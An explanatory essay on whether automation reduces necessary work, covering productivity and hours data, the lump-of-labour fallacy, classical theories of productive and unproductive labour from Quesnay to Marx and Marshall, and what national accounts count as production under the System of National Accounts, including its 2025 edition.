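# Does automation leave less necessary work? Productive and unproductive labour, and the record of working hours

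## What it means for less work to be necessary

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. It is one of the main reasons why labour productivity, the output of an hour of work, has risen so much over the last two centuries. People have therefore repeatedly asked whether a society still needs as much work when an hour yields several times what it once did. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the beginning of 1947. It is now about 5.6 times its level at the beginning of 1947. Yet hours worked in those businesses have also risen, by 0.4 per cent a year since the end of 2019. The economist John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930 that a fifteen-hour week might be enough within a century, but most adults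 in rich countries still hold jobs, and most of those jobs take far more than fifteen hours a week.

Some of the disagreement about whether automation leaves less necessary work is about facts, but much of it is about what "necessary" means and which labour counts as productive. Labour is productive if it creates output or value under a stated definition. Labour which that definition excludes is called unproductive, however useful it may be.

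### Four quantities

"Less work" can mean a fall in any of at least four quantities. The first is the labour requirement, the hours needed to produce a fixed basket of goods and services with current methods. The second is labour demand, the hours employers want to buy at a given wage. The third is the hours people actually work. Germany's statistical office counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and family workers, and leaves out hours that are paid but not worked, such as holidays and sick leave (Destatis, *Employment Hours worked and volume of labour in the national accounts*). The fourth is the number of people employed, regardless of how many hours they work.

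The labour required for a given output can fall without reducing the demand for labour. Shawn Sprague of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What can labor productivity tell us about the U.S. economy?* (2014), imagines a car plant that goes from 20 cars an hour to 30 after new machinery and training. A batch of 600 cars used to take 30 hours and now takes 20, so the labour it requires has fallen by a third. The plant's demand for labour also depends on sales. If it still sells 600 cars, demand falls by a third too. If it sells 900, demand stays the same, and if it sells 1,200, the plant needs 40 hours, a third more than before.

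The total hours worked also don't determine how many people have jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports an economist's remark that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. They are the same in total hours, because a three-day week for everyone and a five-day week for 60 per cent of the workforce both come to 60 per cent of the old total. But the difference for workers is large, since everybody has a job in the first case and two in five have no wage in the second.

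In the recession of 2007 to 2009, American employers mostly took the harsher course of cutting jobs rather than shortening the working week. By the last quarter of 2009, on Sprague's figures, total hours in the business sector were 10 per cent below their level three years earlier. Employment had fallen by 8 per cent and the average week by only about 2 per cent. Output was down 3 per cent and output per hour was up almost 8 per cent, so most of the lost hours would no longer have been needed to produce the old output, and the rest were lost because sales fell.

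Germany's record over a longer period looks quite different. DBnomics' *Germany*, a copy of the federal statistics, lists total hours and hours per worker. Dividing total hours by hours per worker gives the number of people at work.

| Germany | 1991 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours worked | 60.4 billion | 61.4 billion | +2% |
| Hours per person employed | 1,553.5 | 1,331.8 | −14% |
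| People employed | 38.9 million | 46.1 million | +19% |

A reader could conclude from the second row alone that work was running out, or from the third alone that there was a boom. Meanwhile, the labour requirement fell a long way. Output per hour rose by 34.8 per cent between 1991 and 2011 alone, according to official figures in Expatica's *Germans work less, but are more productive*. By 2011 Germany could therefore have made its 1991 output with about 26 per cent fewer hours, but it worked nearly as many hours as before and made more.

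### The hours identity

A piece of arithmetic ties these movements together. Output per head of population equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per head, a breakdown that the OECD's *Labour productivity and utilisation* uses to compare countries. Turned round, it reads:

hours per head = output per head ÷ output per hour

Output here has to be measured in money, because quantities of haircuts and steel can't be added together. Statisticians use value added, which is the value of what an activity produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up. *What is productivity?*, by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, gives the example of a worker who makes 2,000 chocolate bars in a 40-hour week, or 50 bars an hour. If the bars represent $4,000 of value added, the worker's productivity is $100 an hour, which can be compared with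 productivity on a biscuit line in a way that bars per hour can't. Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the total value added in a country in a year, and comparisons over time use GDP adjusted for inflation.

Suppose output per hour rises to 2.5 times its old level and output per head rises to 2.75 times. Hours per head are then 2.75 ÷ 2.5 = 1.10 times what they were, so people work 10 per cent more even though each hour is more productive.

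Stella (2026), in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, a blog essay based on the US national accounts, puts output per hour in American business at two and a half times its 1973 level, so what took forty hours then takes sixteen today. Yet business hours per head of population were 10 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1973. The official index of output per hour is broadly consistent with the essay's productivity figure. It had already more than doubled by the end of 2013, from 49.5 in early 1973 to 107.1.

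The choice of years matters, though. Sprague reports that American businesses used about 194 billion hours of labour in both 1998 and 2013, while their output grew by 42 per cent. Output per hour therefore also grew by 42 per cent, and the identity, applied to totals instead of per head, gives 1.42 ÷ 1.42 = 1. But the population grew by more than 40 million, so hours per head fell over those fifteen years, and their rise since 1973 must have come in other years. All these figures cover only the business sector, which excludes government, non-profit bodies and households and made up about 77 per cent of American GDP in 2025.

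Hours worked per head of population depend not only on the length of the working week but also on the share of the population that is of working age, on unemployment, and on participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. The average Australian worker puts in 14 fewer hours a week than in 1901, according to an article in The Conversation by a contributor to the Productivity Commission's five-yearly review. Yet the Commission's *Australia’s long term productivity experience* (2020), which breaks down the growth of GDP per head from 1901 to 2016, finds that the change in hours per head subtracted only about $50 a week, while higher productivity added some $760. Hours per head can stay nearly steady while each worker's week gets shorter if a larger share of the population works.

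The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain why output per head grew as much as it did. *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time* (Jericho, 2026) gives the common answer that wants grew along with productivity and people kept working to pay for them. That may well be right, but it is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence of its own.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

If machines make the same goods in a quarter fewer hours, the work needed falls by a quarter only if output stays the same. Assuming that it will is an example of what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, which treats the amount of work to be done as fixed, so that whatever one worker or machine does is lost to somebody else. The phrase probably comes from David Schloss. Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID* recounts that he used it in 1891 to explain why trade unionists disliked piecework. They thought that a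 worker who produced as much as possible was taking jobs from the unemployed. *The Lump-of-Labor Fallacy* (2014) cites the French prime minister Pierre Mauroy, who in 1981 urged older workers to retire and free their jobs for their children.

The charge is now a standard reply to fears about artificial intelligence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes it in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, arguing that human wants are not fixed. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as the most expansive version yet of a case the firm's founders had been making for months. The firm has a financial interest in the debate because it invests in AI companies, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

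The charge does establish that an argument from fewer hours per unit to fewer hours in total needs a theory of how many units people will buy. The economist Richard Layard stated the rule in a passage quoted in Angry Bear's *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017), a blog post hostile to it: "The one fatal heresy in economic analysis is to take output as given." The car plant and the German figures show why the theory is needed.

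Anyone who says that work cannot run short is also claiming that output will always grow at least as fast as output per hour. Unlimited wants are not enough to guarantee that, because people must be able to pay for what they want, and producing it must take human labour.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how paid work could run short, using a model in which firms' workers are also their customers. To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose there are ten equal firms, each of which can save 30 by automating. Each time one does, the workers it dismisses cut their spending by 80, spread evenly over all ten firms. A firm that automates alone saves 30 and loses 8 in sales, a gain of 22, while its nine rivals lose 72 between them. Each firm gains 22 by automating whatever the others do, so all of them automate, and each saves 30 but loses 80 in sales. This result depends heavily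 on the model's baseline assumption that the owners of firms spend nothing on these goods. If the owners spent or invested their gains, part of the lost demand would come back. Still, the model gives a coherent account of work running short without assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to be done.

The second condition depends on what machines can do. RethinkX, a think tank, forecasts that by the 2040s machines will do virtually any task, including new ones, as well as people and at a tiny fraction of the cost. Employers would then have little reason to hire people, even if wants grew without limit. ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) takes the opposite view and lists work it expects people to keep doing, from daycare to plumbing to arresting criminals. Both are predictions about technology, so the lump-of-labour argument can't decide between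 them.

Timing is a further difficulty. On the usual account, cheaper goods leave consumers with money to spend elsewhere, and that spending creates jobs. But Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* warns that governments and central banks may react too slowly to the disruption in between, which can be long. After Australia's recession of 1990–91, output and productivity recovered fairly quickly, yet the Productivity Commission found that unemployment did not fall back below its old level until 2003–04. Weak demand caused that recession, not automation, so it is evidence only of how slowly a labour market can recover.

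A single trade can lose its work for good even when the total amount of work does not fall, so a weaver who fears the power loom may be right that weaving jobs will disappear. Philip Wicksteed saw this as the root of lump-of-labour thinking. In *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), he wrote that each group of workers gains when society is rich in everything except what that group supplies.

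### Necessary for what?

The labour requirement is defined for a fixed basket, and someone has to choose the basket. Different choices give very different answers.

If "necessary" work means work needed for survival, the amount has fallen greatly, though more for some goods than for others. The Productivity Commission compares how long an Australian on average earnings had to work to buy various things in 1901 and in 2019. A litre of milk went from about 31 minutes to 2, and a loaf of bread from 20 minutes to under 6. A week's rent on a three-bedroom house fell less, from 22 hours to 12. Counting shelter as well as food therefore leaves far more necessary work than counting food alone. The list of essentials has also grown. Antibiotics did not exist in 1901, and few people would now leave them out.

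If necessary work means the work needed for a given standard of living, the amount depends on the date of the standard and on whose hours are counted. Sixteen hours of average American business labour now produce what forty did in 1973. But by Stella's calculation, which leaves out housing costs, an employee who is not a manager or supervisor has to work thirty-four hours to *buy* what forty hours of such pay bought in 1973. People often quote one figure as if it were the other, though the first is about production and the second about wages. Calculating the hours needed for production properly requires an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. The table makes it possible to add the hours of the farmer, the miller and the lorry driver to those of the baker, and labour content calculations do this for whole baskets of goods.

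Apart from any wasted hours, nearly all of today's work is needed to produce today's output with current methods. That output will require less work only as methods improve. If output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent a year, a forty-hour week could shorten by about fifty minutes after one year and reach twenty-six hours after twenty, provided that output per head stayed the same and nobody else joined the workforce.

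Karl Marx used "necessary labour time" in another sense, to mean the part of the working day in which workers produce the equivalent of their wages.

Necessary work can also mean work that a society needs in order to function, which is the hardest sense to measure. ITIF doubts that anyone would send children to school on a self-driving bus without an adult on board. The bus would arrive without the adult, but most parents would still call the adult's work necessary. Whether that work is also productive depends on how one defines output, which economists were already arguing about in the eighteenth century.

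## How economists from Quesnay to Marshall divided productive from unproductive labour

The argument began in France, where in the 1750s and 1760s the writers known as the Physiocrats held that only work on the land is productive. Their leader was François Quesnay, a physician at the court of Louis XV.

### Quesnay and the surplus of the land

Quesnay wanted to explain growth. According to Econlib's *François Quesnay*, he believed that only farming could yield a surplus that a country could use to produce more the next year. He called this surplus the net product. Suppose a farm harvests 100 sacks of wheat. Seed takes 20 sacks, the people who work there eat 50, and another 10 pay for repairs to the plough. The remaining 20 sacks are the net product. They go to the landowner as rent and can feed servants, soldiers or more farm workers. Quesnay thought a weaver produces no such surplus. If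 the wool costs the equivalent of 30 sacks and the weaver's household eats 40, the cloth sells for 70, which only replaces what was used to make it.

Quesnay therefore divided the country into three classes. Kuruma, a Japanese Marxian economist, lists them as the productive class in agriculture, the landed proprietors and the sterile class. In a dialogue by Quesnay that Meek translated, one speaker points out that the sterile class must include people in trade, the sciences and the arts, as well as magistrates, soldiers and servants. Under this scheme, farmers who sell their own crop are still productive, but dealers who resell it are not. Quesnay wrote in *Tableau Economique* that commerce "multiplies purchases and sales without multiplying things".

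Serrano and Mazat (2016) describe a dispute over whether the surplus is a physical quantity of grain or an amount of value. The advantage of measuring it in grain is that wheat is both the main input and the output of wheat farming, so a farmer can subtract one from the other without knowing any prices. A weaver consumes bread but produces cloth, so this measure cannot show a surplus in weaving however well the trade is doing. Measured in value, weaving can yield a surplus, and farming differs from it in this respect only if the price of cloth never rises above its costs. In *Theories of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, a chapter of his manuscripts on earlier economists, Marx made the point in physical terms, noting that weavers produce more cloth than they wear, just as farmers produce more wheat than they eat.

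Adam Smith had objected that even a trade which only replaces its own costs is not sterile, just as a marriage that produces only two children is not barren, though it adds nobody to the population. He also imagined an artisan who eats ten pounds' worth of corn in the six months after the harvest and makes ten pounds' worth of goods in that time. If a soldier had eaten the corn instead, the country would have ten pounds' worth less at the end of the six months.

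### Smith's two tests

Smith's rule counted manufacturing labour as productive. In *Of the Accumulation of Capital, or of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith (1776) gave two tests for productive labour within a few lines and treated them as one.

One test is whether labour earns the employer a profit. A factory worker adds enough value to the materials to cover the wages and leave a profit, so employers grow rich by hiring many of them. Employers never recover a footman's wages, so keeping many servants makes them poor.

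The other test is whether the work leaves a lasting object that the owner can sell later. Services generally fail it because they "perish in the very instant of their performance". Smith's list of unproductive workers includes the sovereign, judges, the army and navy, clergymen, lawyers, physicians, writers, buffoons and opera singers. He did not think them useless, and he allowed that defending the country might be honourable and necessary. He called defence unproductive because the work done this year cannot be exchanged for defence next year.

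Both tests grew out of the question of why some countries grow richer. Everybody lives on the annual produce, whether they work or not, and whatever feeds unproductive people can't also feed people whose work replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country begins the year with enough food and materials for 100 workers, and that each productive worker makes enough to support 1.25 workers next year. If 80 of the 100 are productive, next year's produce again supports 100. If 90 are productive, it supports 112.5, and if only 70 are, it supports 87.5. On this view, saving changes who consumes without reducing consumption, because the food that would have gone to a rich man's guests and servants goes to workers who reproduce its value with a profit.

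Smith compared towns as evidence. He found people industrious where capital employed them, as in most Dutch towns, and idle and poor where they lived off the spending of a court, as at Rome and Versailles. Edinburgh had gained some trade and industry after the Scottish parliament left. These are an observer's impressions, and Smith attributed the trade of Rouen and Bordeaux to their location. Location may also explain some of the other contrasts.

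The tests agree about the factory worker and the footman, but Marx collected cases in which they conflict:

- A theatre owner who hires an actor recovers the wage from ticket sales, with a profit, but no lasting object remains after the performance. The actor passes the profit test and fails the other.
- A seamstress who sews shirts at a customer's house leaves shirts that the customer could pawn, but the customer makes no profit from her work. She passes the lasting-object test and fails the other.
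- A workman who builds a piano for a piano maker passes both. If a customer buys the materials and has the same workman build the same piano at home, there is still a piano but no profit.

Merchants are also a difficult case for Smith's distinction. He classed them as productive and said their labour fixes itself in a saleable commodity, although a merchant may do nothing to the goods except buy and resell them.

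### Say's immaterial products and Mill's amendment

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that labour could be productive without making a lasting object. A physician examines a patient and prescribes a remedy but leaves behind nothing that the family could store or resell. Yet they pay for the advice just as they would for an object. Say called the advice an immaterial product, which the patient consumes at the moment the physician produces it. He saw no good reason to call a painter productive but not a musician, or to count a box of sweets as wealth but not a good comedy, which gives as solid a pleasure. Smith had already taught that wealth includes the value that work adds to raw materials, and Say thought value should also count when it is not attached to any material.

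Say nevertheless came close to Smith's position when he conceded that immaterial products cannot accumulate. A nation with many musicians, priests and officials might enjoy itself and have excellent government without adding anything directly to its capital. Say also still called effort "unproductive" when it went beyond the point of usefulness. If a government makes the law more intricate, for example, more people have to study it and their clients have to pay them more, but nobody's rights are any safer. His two standards conflict in this case, because the clients' payment ought to make the extra legal advice a product, yet society gets nothing for it.

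The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), considered the dispute one of language and classification. He argued that labour can't create matter, only usefulness, which may end up in a thing, in a person, or in nothing that outlasts the service. Weaving puts it into cloth and teaching puts it into a pupil, while a musical performance leaves no lasting product. Mill would have preferred to call both weaving and teaching productive, because cloth and skill both last. But he thought that most people mean material things when they speak of wealth, so he followed common usage and defined labour as productive if it increases material wealth, directly or indirectly.

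Carriers and dealers are directly productive under this rule, because bringing goods to where people want them makes the goods more useful. The word "indirectly" extends the rule to work that yields no material product of its own, such as an apprentice's learning of a manufacturing trade, which is productive because of the goods the skill will later yield. More strangely, saving a friend's life is productive only if the friend is a productive worker who makes more than he consumes, and missionaries are productive only if they teach practical arts along with religion.

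Mill's rule also leaves it unclear whether soldiers are productive. He first lists the army and navy among those who provide a mere service and leave the country "neither improved nor deteriorated". A few paragraphs later he classes government officials who protect industry as productive, because material wealth on anything like its present scale could not exist without protection. The same argument covers soldiers and, with some stretching, a nurse who gets a machinist back to work or an actor who cheers a machinist up. Once indirect effects count, the label depends on how far one follows the chain of causes, and Mill set no limit.

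### Marx's rule

Marx kept Smith's test of whether labour yields a profit but dropped the requirement that it produce a lasting object. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, a set of manuscripts from 1861 to 1863, he defined productive labour under capitalism as labour that produces surplus value for its employer, meaning value beyond the equivalent of the workers' wages. In his example, a tailor puts twelve hours of labour into a pair of trousers for a wage equivalent to six, so the employer gets the other six hours for nothing.

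The employer spends *c* on materials and equipment and *v* on wages, and ends up with goods worth *c* + *v* + *s*, where *s* is the surplus value. If the cloth and the wear on the tools represent eight hours of labour, the employer has paid for 8 + 6 = 14 hours and owns trousers worth 8 + 6 + 6 = 20 hours. The tailor's labour is productive because *s* is greater than zero.

Marx classed labour by whether it made a profit for an employer, not by what it produced. John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature and later sold it for five pounds, was an unproductive labourer, while a hack who writes books to order for a Leipzig publisher is a productive one. A singer who sells her own songs is unproductive until an entrepreneur hires her to make money for him. A tailor who works at a customer's house is unproductive, even if he gives more labour than the fee covers, because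 the customer wants to wear the trousers, not sell them at a profit. Peasants and craftsmen who employ nobody belong to neither class, since they sell goods and not their labour.

Marx was trying to explain where profit comes from, so he described labour from the employer's side. He did not mean "productive" as praise, and in *Capital* he called it a misfortune to be a productive labourer. His explanation depends on his theory that labour time determines value. Someone who rejects that theory can still ask whether an employer profits from a worker, but the answer no longer explains where the profit comes from.

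Supervision complicates the rule. Marx counted overseers, engineers and managers as productive, because a factory's product comes from its whole workforce. But in the third volume of *Capital* he separated two sides of a supervisor's work. Any large group needs coordination, as an orchestra needs a conductor, and that part is productive. The rest is necessary only because the workers do not own the business and somebody has to make them work for the owners. The same foreman does both, often in the same conversation, so it is hard to say how many hours belong on each side.

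Buying and selling are even harder to classify. Marx counted transport as productive, because moving a commodity changes it in a way that matters to its user and adds to its value. He put off the question of merchants' employees in the *Theories*, but later answered in *Capital* that a change of owner creates no value, however necessary it may be. Suppose a manufacturer sells cloth worth 100 to a merchant for 90, and the merchant sells it for 100. The cloth was already worth 100 when the merchant bought it, so the merchant's profit and the wages of the shop's staff both have to come out of the difference of 10. Staff are partly productive if they store, pack or deliver goods, but selling itself is unproductive.

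This fits badly with the case of the singer. A shop assistant also earns a wage from an employer who makes a profit, which was enough to make the singer productive. To exclude the assistant, Marx needs a further principle, that transferring ownership is not production. But that principle concerns the content of the work, which was supposed to be irrelevant. Unsurprisingly, his followers disagree. Rubin, in *Essays on Marx's Theory of Value*, complained that no other part of the critical literature on Marx contains so much disagreement and confusion. Gough, in *Marx's Theory of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, adds that Marxists dispute whether the distinction is even important, although some have used it to make statistical estimates and others to build theories of class.

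### Seven workers under each rule

The table applies the rules to the same seven workers. Some entries are inferred from a rule, not taken from anything its author wrote about that occupation. The farm worker and the machinist work for wages in profit-making businesses, and the servant works for a private household.

| Is the labour productive? | Quesnay | Smith: profit | Smith: lasting object | Say | Mill | Marx |
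|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factory machinist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic servant | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher, state school | No | No | No | Yes | If the teaching raises material output | No |
| Teacher, for-profit school | No | Yes | No | Yes | If the teaching raises material output | Yes |
| Shop assistant | No | Yes | Yes, if Smith's view of merchants extends to their staff | Yes | Yes | Not for selling |
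| Soldier | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |

Say's column assumes that the work is useful and that there are no more workers than the work needs. Only the farm worker is productive under every rule. The two teachers may give identical lessons, but Marx's rule and Smith's profit test classify them differently because only one works for an employer who makes money from the school.

These differences affect any claim about automation and productive work. Suppose machines replace 100 machinists, who all become teachers in state schools. The number of productive workers falls by 100 under Marx's rule and under either of Smith's tests. It does not change under Say's rule, which counts both jobs as productive, or under Quesnay's, which counts neither. If the machinists instead teach the same lessons for the same hours in for-profit schools, the number does not fall under Marx's rule either.

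### Why the distinction fell out of use

From the 1870s, economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger explained prices by marginal utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from one more unit of something. In *The Construction of Production*, Urban contrasts two families of theory. Objective theories, such as Smith's and Marx's, trace value to the conditions of production, so it makes sense to ask which labour adds value to the product and which is supported by that value. Subjective theories trace value to the buyer's valuation, so a service that someone pays for has value for the same reason a loaf of bread does.

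The marginalist reasoning runs as follows. A person with a fixed budget does best when the last pound spent on each thing brings the same extra satisfaction. If MU stands for marginal utility and P for price, then for bread and concerts:

MU(bread) ÷ P(bread) = MU(concert) ÷ P(concert)

If a loaf costs £2 and a concert £20, the last concert must be worth ten times as much as the last loaf to someone who buys both. Otherwise they would gain by spending less on one and more on the other. The singer and the baker both produce something that buyers value, and prices put the two on a common scale. All labour whose results people willingly pay for therefore produces value, and differs only in how much it produces.

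The argument is weaker for the state school teacher and the soldier, because taxpayers do not choose how much teaching or defence to buy. The pay of teachers and soldiers shows what the government spends rather than what anyone would have offered for the service, and cooking for one's family has no price.

Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, taught the new theory to generations of students, used examples to argue against the old distinction between productive and unproductive labour. The cabinet-maker and the furniture dealer both rearrange matter to make it more useful, he wrote, and neither can do more than that. There may be too many dealers, but there may also be two men at a plough that needs only one. A baker does the same kind of work as a domestic cook who boils potatoes. Some strict definitions, he noted, class an opera singer as unproductive,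 the printer of the tickets as productive, and the usher as unproductive unless he sells programmes.

Marshall called "productive" "a slippery term" which "should not be used where precision is needed", and he hoped it would gradually fall out of use. When the word was used alone, he wanted it to mean productive of the means of production and of durable sources of enjoyment. He thought that a country generally does better to put lasting resources before passing luxuries. He admitted that no sharp boundary separates the durable from the fleeting, but people can also say that tall men have become more common without fixing the height at which tallness begins. His opera house example is therefore an argument against rigid definitions, not proof that they reflected no real difference.

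### Growth and the use of the surplus

The texts support reading the classical distinction as one about growth rather than usefulness. Smith drew it in a chapter on the accumulation of capital and allowed that unproductive work may be necessary, and Mill wrote that the word "unproductive" carried no stigma. On that reading, much of the criticism does not apply. Say's physician is a poor counterexample, because Smith could agree that the patient needed the advice and still ask whether it left the country with more to work with the next year.

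But if growth is its purpose, the classification often fails to identify the work that makes an economy grow. In the country with 100 workers, 80 productive workers were just enough to keep output steady. If five of the 80 became teachers, and their lessons raised the output of each remaining productive worker from 1.25 to 1.35, next year's produce would support 75 × 1.35 = 101.25 workers. The economy would grow although fewer people were productive by Smith's tests. Mill's amended rule allows for this by counting the teachers as indirectly productive, but applying it requires measuring the effect of the lessons first. If they had raised output only to 1.30, the produce would have supported 97.5 workers and the economy would have shrunk.

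The tests also count the making of gold lace and champagne as productive, because these are saleable objects and their makers earn profits for employers, but Mill saw that such goods do nothing for future production. He said much the same of a coat for a man who produces nothing. Once the coat wears out, the community is no richer than if the man had spent the money on an opera seat. Conversely, workers who build a road for the state earn no employer a profit, so the profit test excludes them, yet the road may serve every farm and factory along it for decades.

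Mill concluded that another distinction matters more to a country's wealth, between labour that supplies what the country needs to maintain or increase its productive power, including the necessaries of its productive workers, and labour that supplies everything else. This distinction classifies work by how its product is used, not by the worker's occupation. A baker's loaf may feed a machinist or an idle heir, so applying the distinction requires tracing goods from industry to industry and on to their final consumers.

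Mill's illustration comes close to a measure of necessary work. He supposed that half the productive workers supply productive needs and half supply the rest. If the second half stopped for a year and the public maintained them, everyone would have to live on bare necessaries, but the country could produce as much the following year as before. If the first half stopped instead, the country would be destitute by the end of the year. Mill assumed the equal split rather than estimating it. He thought it a great error to regret that so much labour went beyond necessaries, because it provided for everything people wanted apart from mere living. He did regret how unequally people shared the results and how little most of the results were worth.

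## What national accounts count as production

Marshall hoped economists would stop using the word "productive", but anyone who adds up a country's output still has to decide which activities to include. National accountants decide using a rule called the production boundary. Most economists now define production this way in practice, since GDP and most figures for output per hour depend on it. The rule comes from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual with editions dated 1953, 1968, 1993, 2008 and 2025.

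The boundary is wider than most classical definitions of productive labour. It counts a farm worker, a machinist, a paid servant, a teacher in any kind of school, a shop assistant and a soldier as productive. It also counts drug dealers and unlicensed doctors, as long as they have willing customers. People who cook and care for their own families without pay do not count as productive. Whether work counts depends mostly on who receives the result, and hardly ever on how useful it is.

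### The rule step by step

The United Nations' *Production account*, a 2024 draft chapter for the new edition of its national accounting standard, counts a process as production only if somebody is in charge of it. Fish farming is therefore production, but the growth of wild fish in international waters is not.

Under the third-person test, which the American economist Margaret Reid set out in *Economics of Household Production* (1934), an unpaid activity is productive if the household could hire somebody else to do it. Cooking, washing and childcare pass the test, but eating, sleeping and jogging do not, because people have to do these themselves to benefit from them.

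The test is harder to apply when an activity is valuable partly because of who does it. A babysitter can read a bedtime story, but the child may prefer to hear it from a parent. The United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, a draft of another chapter, cites a definition under which the hired person's service must be worth as much to the household as the family member's, so a parent's reading might fail the test.

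Everything that passes Reid's test falls within what statisticians call the general production boundary, but GDP uses a narrower one. In principle, GDP includes anything people supply to someone outside their own household, whether they sell it or provide it free, as state schools do. It also includes goods that households make for their own use, but not most of the services they provide for themselves.

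| Counts as production | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Growing potatoes for the family | Boiling them for the family |
| Fetching water from a well | Driving the children to school |
| Sewing a shirt to wear | Washing and ironing it |
| Employing a nanny | Looking after one's own child |
| Writing open-source software as a company's employee | Writing it as an unpaid volunteer |

Statisticians need not record a good that households produce for themselves if that output is a trivial part of the national supply of that good, so in a rich country they may well leave out the garden potatoes too.

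### Two exceptions and a wedding

National accounts generally exclude services that households provide for themselves, and housing is the first exception. Suppose a tenant pays £12,000 a year in rent, which counts as output, and then buys the house. Without an adjustment, GDP would fall by £12,000, although the same person lives in the same house. Statisticians therefore estimate what each owner-occupier would pay in rent and add that amount to output. This output takes almost no labour to produce, so including it raises GDP per hour worked.

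The other exception is paid domestic staff, which creates an oddity that the British economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Suppose a widower pays a housekeeper £27,000 a year for 1,800 hours of cooking and cleaning. By convention, the value of her output equals her wages, so she adds £27,000 to GDP. If they marry and she does the same work without a wage, GDP falls by £27,000 and employment falls by one. An allowance from her husband makes no difference, because payments between members of a household don't count as payments for services.

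The wedding also raises measured productivity. The housekeeper produced £15 an hour on this valuation. If the other nine workers in a tiny economy work the same hours and each produce £40 an hour, average output per hour rises from £37.50 before the wedding to £40 after it, an increase of almost 7 per cent, although nobody works differently. Two neighbours could produce the opposite result by hiring each other as housekeepers at £27,000 each, which would add £54,000 to GDP without making their homes any cleaner.

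### How the boundary has moved

Banks are hard to fit into any definition of output, because they earn much of their income from the gap between the interest they charge and the interest they pay. A bank that accepts £1,000 from a household at 2 per cent and lends it to a firm at 5 per cent keeps £30 a year. That £30 could be payment for a service, or just a transfer of income from the borrower and the depositor.

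Under the 1968 edition, accountants recorded the £30 as the bank's output but also as a cost of an imaginary industry that produced nothing, so the two entries cancelled out in GDP. The 1993 edition allocated these services to the bank's customers instead, according to course slides by van de Ven (2022), the lead editor of the 2025 SNA. Accountants now compare each interest rate with a reference rate. If that is 3 per cent, the firm pays £20 more than it would at the reference rate and the household receives £10 less. The firm's £20 is a business cost, which lowers its value added and so cancels out in GDP. The household's £10 is final consumption, so GDP is £10 higher than under the 1968 rule.

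The 2025 edition keeps this approach with some changes. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts on the recommendations* (2023) recommends a single reference rate for domestic loans and deposits, so that a bank's earnings for the risk of borrowing short and lending long count as part of its service. The 2025 edition also changes the treatment of central banks. Singh (2025) explains that the 2008 edition divided their work into market lending, monetary policy and supervision. The new rules treat everything a central bank does as a service to the community, valued at cost.

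The SNA has always counted government services as production, although the classical economists doubted that soldiers and officials were productive. Nobody buys defence or a place at a state school at a market price, so accountants value these services by adding up their costs. The list of costs has grown because accountants began to treat military buildings and equipment as investment in 1993, and added weapons in 2008. Once an asset counts as investment, its yearly depreciation becomes a cost of government and therefore part of government's output.

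The 2025 edition adds a return on the capital that government uses to the value of government output. Suppose a school spends £800,000 on staff and £150,000 on heating and materials, and its building loses £50,000 of value a year. Under the 2008 rule, its output is £1 million and its value added is £850,000. If the building is worth £1 million and the accountants allow a 3 per cent return, they add £30,000 to both figures. Value added per hour of teaching is then 3.5 per cent higher, although the teachers, pupils and lessons are the same. City parks and historical monuments are exempt from the new rule "on pragmatic grounds".

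For much of the twentieth century, the Soviet Union and its allies used a rival system, the Material Product System, as did China until the early 1990s. It drew on Marx and kept much of Smith's preference for material goods. It counted farming, industry, construction, goods transport and trade as production. It excluded education, health care, public administration, defence and banking, and treated the pay of people in those services as a redistribution of income that material production had created. Soviet practice classed a lorry driver who carried coal as productive, but not a bus driver who carried the miners. It also classed shop workers as productive, although Marx had denied that selling creates value.

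If 100 machinists in such an economy became nurses, its net material product would fall, but GDP would count their nursing work, valued at what the state paid them. After the communist governments of Europe fell, their successors adopted the SNA. Some Marxian economists have since reclassified Western accounts in related ways.

### What changed in 2025

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new SNA at its fifty-sixth session, on 4–7 March 2025 (United Nations, *Report on the fifty-sixth session*, 2025). The new edition hardly changes which household activities count as production. *Production Boundary of the SNA*, from the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CISSTAT), reproduces the 2008 edition's list of what counts. The 2024 draft has essentially the same list, but explicitly mentions electricity and heat that households produce with solar panels, wind power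 and heat pumps.

For businesses the changes are larger. According to a United Nations background note, counting data and marketing assets as investment may have a significant effect on GDP, as may the new costing of government output. The 2008 edition already treated databases as investment, but it left out the cost of producing the data in them. Under either edition, a firm with sales of £1 million that buys £400,000 of goods and services from other firms has a value added of £600,000. If some of its staff spend the year gathering data on customers for the firm's own long-term use, at a cost of £50,000, the accountants now add that sum to its output. Value added rises to £650,000, so output per hour is about 8 per cent higher than under the old rule. Statisticians can revise earlier years in the same way to keep the series consistent, but a comparison of an unrevised figure with a new one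 would include an increase due only to the change of definition.

The new edition also gives more prominence to net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation and, for the first time, the depletion of natural resources. A country that depletes its oil fields will look less productive by net product per hour than by GDP per hour, because part of what its workers produce only offsets the wealth they have used up.

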